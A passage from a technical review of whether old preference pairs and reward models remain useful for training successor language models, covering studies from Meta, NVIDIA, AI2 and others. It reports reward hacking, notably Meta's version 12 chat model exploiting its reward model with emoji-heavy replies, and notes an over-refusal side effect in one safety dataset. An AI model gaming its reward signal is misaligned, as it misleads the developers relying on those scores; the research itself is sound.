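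Geng and colleagues also found that improving the preferred response stopped helping much once it was as good as the model's own, which seems to contradict Pan and colleagues. The choice of benchmark probably explains part of the disagreement. Pan and colleagues saw their largest effect on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge rates general answers. Moving from the second-worst to the best preferred response added 10.7 points there, but only 1.1 points on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and 0.9 on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions. Geng and colleagues averaged eleven benchmarks, most of which have definite answers.

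Their work also gives the most useful comparison of data sources for Tülu 3. Tülu 3's developers collected responses to 271,000 prompts from a pool of models that included the one in training, and paid roughly $10,000 for GPT-4o to judge them. Replacing this data with the pairs from two small Qwen models, which no judge had labelled, gave an average score of 63.4, against 63.0 with the original data. Leaving out the model's own responses therefore did not lower the average score, although the labels and the quality of the responses changed at the same time. The same substitution worked for OLMo 2 7B, which scored 55.0 with the Qwen pairs and 54.8 with its developers' own preference data.

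A smaller experiment trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to prefer its own responses to those of the 3B version, which raised its average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3. The weak UltraFeedback pairs, all written by models rated clearly below the 3B version, had raised the same average to 64.5. The prompts differed, but these results don't suggest that the model needed to be trained on its own responses.

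The Allen Institute for AI applied the idea on a larger scale in *Olmo 3* (2025). Its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model had already learned from stronger models' worked solutions, and further training to imitate Qwen 3 32B made it worse. The institute instead paired responses from Qwen 3 32B with much poorer ones from Qwen 3 0.6B and trained the model to prefer the better responses. The average over ten benchmarks rose from 70.1 to 72.7. Scores rose from 67.8 to 75.1 on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench and from 57.6 to 62.7 on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, but fell from 77.9 to 75.9 on IFEval. The advantage remained after reinforcement learning, when the model averaged 74.1 with the preference stage and 71.9 without it. These figures compare training on the Qwen pairs with no preference training, not with training on new pairs made from Olmo's own responses.

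In September 2026, the chip maker AMD published a model trained on 150,000 of Olmo 3's preference pairs (*Instella-MoE Technical Report*, 2026). Unlike Olmo 3, the model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks. The first attempt at training on the pairs lowered accuracy, although the same recipe had not done so in a conventional model.

The problem turned out to be the training settings. Mechanisms that spread work evenly among the experts were still running at strengths chosen for earlier stages, and they changed the first-choice expert for 54% of tokens. Switching them off reduced that to 5%, and training on the pairs then raised the average score from 71.6 to 72.7. On the same benchmarks, Olmo 3 7B had gone from 69.3 to 69.8. Both models got better at coding but worse at following precise instructions, each losing more than four points on IFEval,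 so the side effect carried over between models along with the benefit. AMD's first attempt also shows that when a reuse experiment fails, the old data isn't necessarily the cause.

### The same pair can be worth more to one model than to another

These studies judge whole datasets. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, estimate the value of each pair to a particular model. They start from an influence score, which asks whether a training step on a pair $d$ would also reduce the loss on a separate validation set:

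$$I(d) \approx \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{val}}(\theta)\cdot\nabla_\theta\,\ell_d(\theta)$$

Here $\ell_d$ is the DPO loss on the pair and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{val}}$ is the average loss on the validation set. When their gradients point in similar directions, the score is positive and the pair should help. Both gradients depend on the model's current parameters, $\theta$, so the score depends on the model as well as the pair.

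The team divided 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs into thirds by this score and continued training two small models on each third. The lowest third made the models worse at ranking held-out pairs. The models overfit on the highest third, becoming very confident about a few pairs and less accurate on many others. The middle third worked best. Zhang, Wang and colleagues explain that human preferences are too varied for any validation set to represent exactly, so a pair that matches the set too closely isn't necessarily good.

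Computing these scores took about ten hours for a model with one billion parameters, while the team's substitute took five minutes. The substitute uses two quantities that need no gradients: the DPO margin on the pair, and the difference between the current model's loss and the loss of a copy trained on the validation set. The team keeps pairs that fall in the middle range on both.

They then applied the method to larger Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models, using UltraFeedback pairs labeled by GPT-4. UltraFeedback dates from 2023, before either model family existed, so all of its pairs are off-policy for both. The table shows how often each trained model beat its fine-tuned starting point on AlpacaEval prompts, as judged by an AI model.

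| Training pairs | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B Base |
|---|---|---|
| All | 78.4% | 63.9% |
| The 64% selected for that model | 87.1% | 71.5% |
| The 36% dropped | 61.2% | 58.3% |

The old pairs improved both models, but Qwen, which had a much higher quality score before training, improved less. Selecting pairs helped both models. These figures less clearly support the claim that a pair good for one model may harm another, because even the dropped pairs usually improved the models. One exception was Qwen on Vicuna-Bench, a small set of chat questions, where training on the dropped pairs reduced its win rate to 46.9%.

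The selections for two models from the same family, such as two sizes of Pythia, overlapped more than selections for models from different families. An earlier selection may therefore partly carry over to a successor of similar design. Repeating the selection requires no new labels for the old pairs, but it requires a validation set that represents current preferences. Zhang, Wang and colleagues took theirs from UltraFeedback itself, but a developer whose standards had changed would have to collect a new one.

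### Why the results disagree

The retention rate roughly measures how much training value preference pairs keep when they are reused to train a different model. It is the gain from another model's pairs divided by the gain from an equal number of the model's own pairs. On AlpacaEval 2 with UltraFeedback, the rate is about 0.3 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct in Sun's experiments and 2.3 for Zephyr. After one round of training on UltraFeedback, Zephyr's rate drops to 0.2. In Li and Khashabi's experiments, the rate is 0.9 for the Tülu 3 precursor and 1.2 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

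The two Llama results are hard to reconcile. The models are closely related and started within half a point of each other, and both studies used DPO with UltraFeedback's prompts. Other models' responses added about 3 points in each study, but the model's own responses added 9.5 points in one and only 2.9 in the other. The two teams used different models to label the pairs, and the choice of labeller may matter as much as the choice of responses. Training settings may matter too, and Li and Khashabi warn that they could not search them thoroughly.

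Zephyr's change between rounds is easier to explain, because the labeller stayed the same and only the stage of training changed. The strength of the source also matters. UltraFeedback includes responses far better than anything Zephyr could write at first, whereas EuroLLM had little to learn from aya-3B. Results also vary by task, since Llama's own pairs helped with code and hurt creative writing in the same experiment. A retention rate measured for one model on one benchmark is therefore a poor predictor of the rate for another model or benchmark.

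Almost none of these studies trained a successor on its predecessor's pairs, which makes the evidence less useful to a developer deciding what to do with an old dataset. The pairs came instead from a pool of models, a stronger model or an unrelated smaller one. The weak UltraFeedback pairs come closest, because models older and weaker than Llama 3 wrote them, but those were many different models. The RePO tests trained Llama and Gemma models on Qwen's mathematics solutions, so they also crossed between families instead of generations.

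The direct comparisons by Sun, by Li and Khashabi, and by Zhang, Basirat and Elliott also did not test old labels. In each, one model labelled both sets of pairs under a single standard, so even the old responses had up-to-date labels. A developer reusing past human judgements would not have these. The main exception is StalePO, whose experiments at Amazon trained a new system on human corrections of older systems' translations. Plain DPO did not improve the new system, but Amazon did not compare the old corrections with fresh ones.

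Researchers could test this directly by training one copy of a successor model on human comparisons of its predecessor's responses and another on the same number of new human comparisons of its own responses. If the first copy performed worse, a third copy trained on the old responses with new human labels would show how much of the gap came from the old responses and how much from the old labels.

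## How well an old reward model judges and trains a new model

An old reward model may rank a new model's responses wrongly, or it may rank them correctly and still be a poor guide in training. A developer can check the ranking by having people compare some of the new responses and counting how often the reward model's rankings match theirs. Poor guidance is harder to detect because it shows only in the finished model.

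### Accuracy on later batches of comparisons

Meta has published an unusually detailed record of how reward models perform while the model they judge keeps changing. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a chat model that plays characters designed by users of Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Seven versions came before the public launch in July 2024, and Meta released the other eight between August 2024 and April 2025. Meta wanted people to chat more, so annotators chose the more engaging of two replies.

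After each release, Meta selected recent conversations with the latest version and had annotators compare possible replies. It then retrained its reward models on all the comparisons collected so far and used them to train the next version. The chat models and the reward models both started from Llama 3.1 70B, so each new version was a fresh post-training run on the same base model, which is a smaller change than moving to a new base.

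Nie and colleagues report the accuracy of four reward models on comparisons in which annotators read an existing conversation and judged only the final reply. The models were trained on all data up to 23 September, 18 October, 18 November and 29 December 2024, respectively. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Reward model trained on data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
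|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The September model was 15 points less accurate on the October batch than on the September batch, though the two closed only 25 days apart. Retraining with the October comparisons raised accuracy on the October batch to 72.1% and lowered it on the September batch by one point. The November and December models were both more accurate on the September batch than the September model had been.

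Results were worse when annotators chatted with a character themselves and compared two replies at each turn. The September model's accuracy was 60.8% on its own batch of these live chats, but 50.3%, 50.0% and 51.3% on the next three, about what guessing would give. Retraining raised accuracy on October's live chats to 64.4%.

After the first drop, the September model's accuracy stopped falling. On existing conversations, it did as well on the December batch as on the October one, although the chat model had changed further by then. If changes in the chat model's writing were the main cause, accuracy should have kept falling. More likely, each batch has peculiarities, such as popular characters or topics, that help a reward model only on that batch. Nie and colleagues also conclude that each batch contains fairly distinct preferences. If so, the 72.5% overstated how much the September model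 had learned about people's preferences in general.

Checking an old reward model in this way takes few new labels. With 400 fresh comparisons, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about 2.5 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish 57% from 72%.

### Label noise and changed tasks

Annotators often disagree about which reply is more engaging, which makes every reward model look less accurate. Nie and colleagues measured this effect by having three annotators judge each pair in a sample of user conversations. A baseline reward model that had not trained on this sample agreed with one randomly chosen annotator on 59.0% of pairs. On the pairs where all three annotators agreed, it matched them 66.8% of the time. Training on the unanimous pairs raised the second figure to 70.9% but left the first at 59.0%, so testing with one label per pair missed an improvement of four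 points.

Noise of this kind cannot explain the September model's drop, however. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong at random, and a reward model is right about a share $a$ of the pairs. It then agrees with the labels at a rate of

$$a(1-\varepsilon) + (1-a)\,\varepsilon$$

The retrained model agreed with 72.1% of the October labels, so at most 27.9% of them can be wrong. If 27.9% were wrong, the retrained model would be right every time and the September model 66% of the time. If 20% were wrong, the retrained model would be right 87% of the time and the September model 62%. Wrong labels therefore make both the September model's accuracy and the gap between the two models look smaller than they are. On the live chats, the same calculation gives the September model an accuracy of at most 51%.

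Changes in the task are harder to rule out. Meta revised the questions it asked annotators as it added features and found new faults. Version 9 could create images on request, and version 10 could also send them without being asked. A reward model trained on earlier conversations would have had little basis for judging replies with images.

Nie and colleagues say they kept the annotation guidelines consistent and adjusted them only when necessary. The retraining results support this. If annotators had begun to prefer a different kind of reply, a reward model trained on all the labels would have had to compromise between old and new standards. Instead, the December model agreed with the September labels slightly more often than the September model had. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a model with 70 billion parameters might learn a separate standard for each period if the conversations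 look different enough. But it suggests that the old labels were still sound and contained too little information about later conversations.

### High scores and low engagement in version 12

Version 12 shows what can happen when training relies too heavily on a reward model. Before each release, Meta measured how often its reward models preferred the new version's replies to the previous version's. On conversations with users, successful versions won 50% to 65% of these comparisons. Version 12 won 70.7%, which looked like unusually good progress.

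Meta then gave randomly chosen users the new version for a week and compared them with users of the old one. It measured how regularly people used the characters, which it calls engagement breadth, and how much those people used them, which it calls depth. Version 12 raised breadth by 0.05% and lowered depth by 2.9%. Version 11 had raised breadth by 4.5% and depth by 18.2%.

Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed version 12 towards replies on which the reward model was unreliable. Its replies contained many more emojis than those of most other versions. Its win rate of only 43.7% on conversations from internal testing had also been a warning. Meta now treats a large gap between the two win rates as a danger sign and aims for a win rate of about 60%, with 65% as the limit.

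Meta regularly retrained its reward models on fresh labels, but this did not prevent the exploitation. A developer that reuses an old reward model has at least as much reason to watch for it. Meta's safeguards are cheap to copy, since comparing win rates on two sets of prompts requires no new labels. The final check was more expensive, because only the live test showed that people were using version 12 less.

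### Old conversations as prompts

Meta also tested whether the age of the prompts matters. It trained two copies of the same checkpoint with reinforcement learning, one on conversations with the latest version and the other on conversations with earlier versions. In a live test, the copy trained on recent conversations had 10.6% higher engagement depth and 1.6% higher breadth.

The test compared only prompts. In both cases the policy wrote new replies and a reward model scored them, so the result does not show that old labels are worse than new ones. But it limits the idea that prompts age slowly. A prompt taken from the middle of a chat includes the earlier model's replies, unlike a question such as "Who won the Euro 2024".

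Those replies can influence training in ways that a reward model does not control. In another experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so emojis could not raise the score. The policy's average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute the rise to the policy imitating earlier turns in the conversation. Old chats can therefore pass an old model's habits to its successor. Users' interests may also have changed between the two sets of conversations, and the live test cannot separate these causes.

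A developer could probably keep old conversations and have the new model rewrite the assistant's side of them. Meta instead cleaned the prompts before training by removing repetitive phrases and repairing broken formatting.

### Training with a reward model from a different starting point

Meta's batches show how well old reward models rank new replies, but Meta did not publish a test of training a new version against a months-old reward model. RewardBench 2 compares ranking and training more directly. Malik and colleagues trained the same starting policy with PPO against each of 17 reward models separately. That policy, the fine-tuned precursor of Tülu 3 8B, averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks before this training. For comparison, DPO on Tülu 3's preference data raised the average to 60.3.

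They measured ranking in two ways. In the benchmark, a reward model usually has to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing would score about 25%. In the other test, best-of-16, the Tülu policy generated 16 responses to each prompt, and the one the reward model scored highest counted as the policy's answer. The best-of-16 scores come from a different set of tasks, so they can be compared with one another but not with the scores after PPO.

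| Reward model started from | Preference data | Number of models | Benchmark accuracy | Best-of-16 score | Score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | Tülu 3 pairs, with or without Skywork pairs | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Tülu 3 pairs with deliberately flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Skywork pairs only | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
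| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu 3 pairs, with or without Skywork pairs | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The reward models that started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were the best at ranking the Tülu policy's responses, yet training against them improved the policy by only 0.4 to 2.3 points. The matched reward models improved it by 5.4 to 6.6 points.

The preference data did not cause the gap. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on the Tülu 3 pairs with the same learning rate and for the same length of time. Two that started from Tülu led to policy scores of 59.5 and 60.3, while one that started from Llama Instruct led to 56.4. The policy therefore gained less than half as much from the same comparisons when the reward model started from Llama Instruct. The gap remained when they repeated the Llama-based runs with a weaker penalty for moving away from the reference model.

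This is striking because Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct share a Llama base and differ only in their post-training. Two of the nine matched reward models started from the final version of Tülu 3, after its own reinforcement learning, yet they trained the earlier Tülu checkpoint as well as the others did. Using a different post-training recipe did harm that adding a stage to the same recipe did not. Developers often change the recipe between generations, and a new base model would be a larger change than any in this experiment.

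Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy a good reward model's training recipe rather than use its checkpoint. A developer with old preferences would train a new reward model that starts from the new language model, using the old comparisons and training settings. The developer needs to have kept both, because the old reward model's parameters alone are not enough.

Reward models trained only on the Skywork pairs, a collection of 80,000 comparisons from existing datasets, led to lower scores even though they started from Tülu. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the prompts, which differed from those used in PPO. If the successor has to handle new kinds of request, refitting a reward model on the old comparisons may not be enough.

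In the table, benchmark accuracy among the nine matched reward models ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, but the policies trained with them all scored about 60. The policy trained with the least accurate reward model scored slightly higher than most of the others. This suggests that an old reward model that has become somewhat less accurate may still train a successor well, provided the reward model started from a closely related model. However, this evidence all comes from one policy with 8 billion parameters, and only three of the reward models started from Llama Instruct.

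### Why good ranking may not lead to good training

Reinforcement learning depends on how far apart the scores are, whereas best-of-16 depends only on which score is highest. Malik and colleagues cite research in which the spread of a reward model's scores affected how much a policy learned. In the Euro 2024 example, the successor gives the long correct answer (A) 70% of the time and the short correct answer (B) 29% of the time. Suppose two reward models both correctly rank B above A, one by 2 points and the other by 0.1, and give the two wrong answers the same score as A. With $\beta$ at 1, the best policy under the first reward model gives B 75% of the time. Under the second, it gives B 31% of the time, almost the same as before training.

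A reward model's starting point may also influence which text it ranks highly. Malik and colleagues collected responses to 977 prompts from eight language models and had many reward models rank them. Reward models tended to rank text from their own starting model, or from its close relatives, slightly higher than other reward models did, even when the preference data was the same. A reward model built on a predecessor could therefore make the successor write more like the predecessor. The PPO runs provide no direct evidence for either explanation.

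Raychev and colleagues found a similar mismatch while training a single judge of short stories. The judge agreed with their reference judge on 79.2% of held-out pairs after 250 training steps and on 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained the better policy, according to the same reference judge. The reference judge also rated policies trained with judges that answer immediately above those trained with judges that reason first. When a different language model compared 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of policies, it preferred the story from the higher-rated kind in only 42. The mismatch between ranking and training may therefore depend partly on which judge evaluates the policies.

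### Old comparisons in a new reward model

Refitting a reward model on old comparisons is worthwhile only if they add something to the new ones. Meta's results do not show whether they do, because Meta trained every reward model in its table on all the data available at the time. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulating four rounds of RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human annotators.

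In each round, the latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the simulated annotator chose between them. Wolf and colleagues then trained a much smaller reward model, with 70 million parameters, and used it to train a policy with 410 million parameters. In the main comparison, the policy started from the same fine-tuned model in every round. Wolf and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the reward model's training data: only the newest 1,000 pairs, all the pairs from every round, or 1,000 pairs drawn equally from all rounds.

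After one round, policies that moved far from their starting point collapsed, and the simulated annotator rated them below zero. By the fourth round, all three methods avoided this. Pooling all the pairs gave the best policies. The mixture of 1,000 pairs did slightly better than the newest 1,000 but worse than the full pool, so Wolf and colleagues attribute the advantage of pooling mainly to the amount of data.

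In the fourth round, the mixture trained a slightly better policy than the same number of entirely new pairs, even though three quarters of its pairs came from earlier rounds. Old comparisons were therefore about as useful as new ones, at least once the reward model had some of each. In Anthropic's experiment with 44,000 comparisons, a mixture of old and new clearly beat the same number of comparisons from the earliest models alone. Some new comparisons seem necessary, but there is little sign that all of them have to be new.

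The simulation favored old data in two ways. First, the simulated annotator used the same standards throughout, whereas a developer may revise its annotation instructions between generations. Second, the policies in different rounds were closely related because they all started from the same fine-tuned model. A successor with a new base model may have less in common with the model whose outputs were compared in the old data.

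Wolf and colleagues also tried keeping the old reward models instead of the old pairs. They averaged the models' scores, used the lowest score, or averaged the models' parameters. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging scores or parameters was no real improvement on using the latest reward model alone. With 160-million-parameter reward models, averaging the scores and using the lowest score both came close to pooling the pairs by the fourth round. Both require every old reward model to score each response during training. Pooling the pairs needs only one reward model, although training it takes longer as the data grows.

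Errors from an early reward model can also persist in the policy. When Wolf and colleagues continued training from the previous round's policy, policies that had already exploited a flawed reward model often failed to recover, even though later reward models were better. Restarting from the fine-tuned model worked most reliably. A successor trained from a fresh base avoids this problem because it reuses the old comparisons but not the old policy.

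### Transfer to another model family

A reward model can improve a policy from a different family. In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) began by using an existing reward model based on Llama 3 to choose preference pairs for DPO training of Mistral-7B-Instruct. One round of training raised Mistral's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 19.4% to 42.0%.

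They also developed a way to update the reward model without new human labels. First, they use the reward model to train a policy, which was Llama-3-8B-Instruct in their main experiment. They then assume that the policy's responses are better after training than before, and add pairs of new and old responses to the reward model's training data. They drop any pair in which the reward model strongly prefers the old response.

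The updated reward model worked better than the original for both policies. After two updates, it raised Mistral's win rate to 46.8%. With Llama, three rounds of DPO using the original reward model reached 47.2%, while two rounds with a reward model update in between reached 54.1%. The original was still useful without any update, since it accounted for more than four fifths of Mistral's total gain.

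The update's assumption that a newer model's replies are better can be wrong. The reward model scored version 12 of Meta's chat model much higher than its predecessor, but people used it less. Retraining the reward model to prefer version 12's replies would have reinforced the error. The filter would probably not have helped, because it relies on the same reward model. Shi and colleagues limit the risk by also training on pairs that the original reward model had labelled, and by stopping when a new policy wins fewer than 60% of comparisons with the previous one. Both safeguards still depend on the reward model's scores.

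The Mistral result may be compatible with RewardBench 2, where even a different post-training recipe did harm. Shi and colleagues did not compare their reward model with one that started from Mistral, which might have done better still. Malik and colleagues' mismatched reward models also improved the Tülu policy, but by much less than matched ones did. The training method may also explain part of the difference, because DPO needs only the order of the responses and so avoids the problem of scores that are too close together. A developer that has kept its old reward model but lost the comparisons may therefore get better results by using the model to rank responses than by using it for reinforcement learning. No experiment here compares the two methods with the same mismatched reward model.

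### Transfer to another language

In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) tested a different kind of transfer: they trained a reward model on preferences in one language and used it to improve a model's responses in another. They tested this on summaries in six languages, including Turkish and Vietnamese, and on conversations in English, Spanish and Russian. In some tests, human judges preferred the improved model's responses more than 70% of the time over those of the fine-tuned model it started from.

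For summaries, translating the old comparisons and training a new reward model on them took more work than using the old reward model directly, and was slightly less effective. Wu and colleagues compared the two approaches with another language model as the judge. Averaged over all 30 combinations of two different languages, responses chosen by the original reward model won 58.8% of comparisons with the starting point's responses, against 57.5% for a reward model trained on translated data.

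Sometimes a reward model from another language even outperformed one trained on the policy's own language. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because a reward model from another language is harder for the policy to exploit. If a Spanish reward model overvalues certain Spanish words, a policy that writes Spanish can learn to use them constantly. The words an English reward model overvalues would rarely appear in Spanish text. Wu and colleagues found weak support for this in the summary data, where word counts alone predicted a reward model's scores slightly better in its own language than in others. A successor that writes in its predecessor's language is unlikely to have the same protection, because it can still use the words that the old reward model overvalues.

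The reward models and policies in these experiments also shared a multilingual base model, so the reward models were more like the matched ones in RewardBench 2 than like one left over from an earlier generation. The results show that judgements can remain useful for text very different from the text people compared, but the experiments did not test whether an already trained reward model remains useful after the base model changes.

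## What developers report doing with old preference data

Few developers have published controlled tests of reuse, but several have described what they kept from one model to the next. In most recent accounts, developers keep old prompts, have current models write new responses to them, and use old human comparisons mainly to train reward models. These accounts are weaker evidence than experiments, because prices, delivery dates and licences also influence what a developer uses.

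### Llama 2 and Llama 3

Meta's recipes for Llama 2 (2023) and Llama 3 (2024) are dated, but Meta described them in unusual detail. For Llama 2, it collected about 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches, and Lambert counts 14 stages of collection. Annotators wrote a prompt and chose between responses from two variants of the model. Meta gathered new comparisons before each round of training because it expected the reward model to become less accurate as the chat model's responses changed.

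Meta also had about 1.5 million comparisons from public datasets, including Anthropic's HH-RLHF and answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. It started with these while still collecting its own, then kept them because they did no visible harm and might make the reward model harder to exploit. Meta trained the helpfulness reward model on all of its own helpfulness comparisons and an equal amount of other data, drawn from its safety comparisons and the public datasets. It did not show that the public data helped, but its experience is evidence against the idea that comparisons of other models' responses make a reward model worse.

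Meta had more trouble with Llama 2 when it discarded old responses. It trained the model partly by rejection sampling, in which a model writes several responses to a prompt and then learns to imitate the one with the highest reward score. At first, each version learned only from responses sampled from the previous version. The third version was worse at some tasks, such as writing rhyming lines. Meta then added the best responses from all earlier versions and reported a considerable improvement, but gave no figures. The reused data were responses to imitate, already selected by the reward model, rather than preference pairs.

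Llama 3 went through six rounds of post-training, and Meta collected new comparisons in each. Meta trained each round's reward model on all the preference data it had collected so far, but used only the latest batches for DPO. Those batches contained responses from the best models of the previous rounds, so they were closer to what the current model would write.

This split fits how the two methods work, since only DPO trains the model on the old texts themselves. Meta explained its choice but gave no results for DPO on all the batches. It is also unclear whether the data for Llama 3's reward model included any comparisons from Llama 2. The average example was about 1,040 tokens long, up from about 800 for Llama 2, so much of the data must have been new.

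Meta also used the annotators' prompts to create data for supervised fine-tuning. The latest chat model generated 10 to 30 new responses to each prompt, and the reward model selected the best one. Meta made new prompts more complex as the model improved.

Meta's schedule does not prove that older batches were no longer useful for DPO. In 2024, Lambert suggested in his newsletter, Interconnects, that developers train in several rounds mostly for practical reasons. Vendors deliver comparisons in batches, and developers can use small training runs to check whether a project is on track before all the data arrives. His textbook adds that buyers can expect to discard more of the early batches because of quality problems, while they and the vendor are still adjusting the task. An early batch can therefore be worse for reasons unrelated to the model that wrote the responses.

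Lambert also reported that his former team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, tried and failed to transfer comparisons collected for one model to another. He gave no details except that the data came from a small paid contract, so the problem could have been the amount of data as much as its source.

### HelpSteer3 in NVIDIA's later models

NVIDIA has used HelpSteer3, the set of human comparisons that supplied the Euro 2024 example, for much longer. Its responses come from models popular in August 2024. In April 2026, 20 months later, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) listed it among the data for a new reward model.

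NVIDIA also reused text when it built its datasets. Wang and colleagues took the prompts and responses from an existing collection, HelpSteer3 Feedback, and added preference labels. For the previous generation of datasets, NVIDIA published ratings of individual responses in *HelpSteer2* (2024) and preference labels four months later in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024). It held the labels back at first because it lacked the resources to test whether they were useful.

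*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a reward model trained on 82,000 preference pairs from HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and NVIDIA's own collection. If NVIDIA used both public datasets in full, they supplied about 60% of the pairs. To keep some of the remaining pairs from being too easy for the reward model, NVIDIA had a stronger model write the bad response and a weaker model write the good one, for example by giving the stronger model a slightly different question.

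Four other reports, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), show how NVIDIA's practice developed. All the reward models in the table are generative, meaning they write out their reasoning before they score two responses. Arena is a website where visitors compare responses from different models.

| Report | Reward model started from | Preference data |
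|---|---|---|
| *Nemotron 3 Nano*, December 2025 | Qwen3 235B | HelpSteer3, part of a public Arena dataset, synthetic safety data |
| *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, March 2026 | Qwen3 235B | The same as for Nano |
| *Nemotron 3 Super*, April 2026 | Qwen3 235B | HelpSteer3, parts of the Arena dataset, newer human comparisons |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, June 2026 | Ultra after supervised fine-tuning | More data than before, sources not listed |
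| *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, October 2026 | A new variant of Ultra's reward model | A blend similar to Ultra's, plus new preference data |

For Nano, NVIDIA trained the reward model to reproduce the human scores for the old responses. Nano then generated 16 new responses to each of the same prompts. The reward model compared each response with the next one in a circle, using 16 comparisons per prompt instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. NVIDIA therefore reused the old prompts and judgements in Nano's reinforcement learning without training Nano on the old responses.

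The reward models for Nano, Cascade 2 and Super came from a different family than the models they trained. In RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues found that even a different post-training recipe made a reward model much less useful for PPO. That result may not apply here, because NVIDIA's reward models were much larger and reasoned before scoring. Still, NVIDIA built the next reward model on Ultra itself. It increased the reward model's size and training data because it had noticed that larger and more capable policies were more likely to exploit weaknesses in the reward model, especially a smaller or less capable one.

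That larger collection probably still included HelpSteer3. If so, NVIDIA kept using the old comparisons after it had replaced the reward models first trained on them. It is hard to tell how much the comparisons contributed, because the data, the reward model and the policy all changed at the same time.

Ultra's reward model can also follow written principles, which NVIDIA could change without retraining it. After each round of reinforcement learning, NVIDIA looked for weaknesses in the policy and collected data to address them. For 3.5 Super, it updated the data about the model's identity and capabilities, since an old answer to "Who are you?" would name the wrong model. It also focused more on preventing the model from mixing languages. Both changes suggest that new data is most valuable where the old data is wrong or does not address a current fault.

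### Passing preferences on through a teacher

For Ultra and 3.5 Super, NVIDIA did not apply the reward model only to the final model. It trained a separate chat specialist, or teacher, and then transferred the teacher's behaviour to the final model, called the student. The student writes its own responses, and the teacher assigns a probability to every token in them. For a token $y_t$ in context $c_t$, the size and direction of the update depend on

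$$\hat A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t\mid c_t) - \log \pi_S(y_t\mid c_t)$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi_S$ the student. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the student 0.2, the value is about 0.69, and training makes the token more likely. If the two agree, the value is zero. This is another way to store preferences in a model and pass them on without using the original pairs.

The method worked less well when NVIDIA had trained the teacher and student very differently. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* suggests that differences in their fine-tuning data led the student to write responses that were unfamiliar to the teacher, which made the teacher's probabilities less reliable. To address this, NVIDIA first fine-tuned the student briefly on some of the teacher's data. For 3.5 Super, it started the student and its specialist teachers from the same checkpoint. A teacher from an earlier generation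 would not share a starting checkpoint with the student, so a developer would probably need the brief fine-tuning or something like it.

### Old prompts with new responses

Developers who use AI feedback can easily make new preference pairs for each model. *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes two Japanese models, a conventional one with 8.6 billion parameters and a mixture of experts with 32 billion. Each has its own DPO dataset, and most of the prompts came from data the team had already used for supervised fine-tuning.

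Each model wrote four responses to each prompt, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored them. For most prompts, the scores ran from 1 to 10, and Liu and colleagues paired the best response with the worst if the best scored above 6 and at least 2 points higher than the worst. They then dropped pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, which left 154,561 pairs for the smaller model and 144,131 for the larger one.

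Besides differing in wording, the two datasets contain different numbers of pairs from the same source. Prompts from a collection of Japanese school mathematics produced 3,929 pairs for the smaller model and 2,402 for the larger one. If both models received the same number of these prompts, the most likely explanation is that the larger model's four answers were more often too similar in quality to form a pair. A prompt can therefore become less useful as models improve, even if it is still valid.

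No person compared the responses in LLM-jp's two datasets, so making the second required little beyond computing time. The decision to make both therefore does not show that sharing one would have been worse. If the team had used human annotators, it would have had a much stronger reason to share.

*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) gives a practical reason for using a model's own responses. The model's developers took writing prompts from their fine-tuning data, sampled responses and scored them with their own reward model. For safety training, they considered using refusals written by people. These may have been good answers, but the fine-tuned model assigned them very low probability, and training towards them made it refuse too often and lose other abilities. Refusals generated by the model itself did not have these side effects. The finding concerns text written by people, and responses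 from a close predecessor would probably be closer to the model's own writing.

*Thomson* (2026) describes a model made by further training existing ones. Earlier stages of the model's training had weakened some of its abilities, and the developers used DPO to restore them. They started with mathematics, science, safety and other data from NVIDIA's Nemotron collection, had several open models write new responses, and asked an AI judge to compare these in pairs. They gave the judge the original answer as a reference, so that answer could influence the labels without being one of the responses compared.

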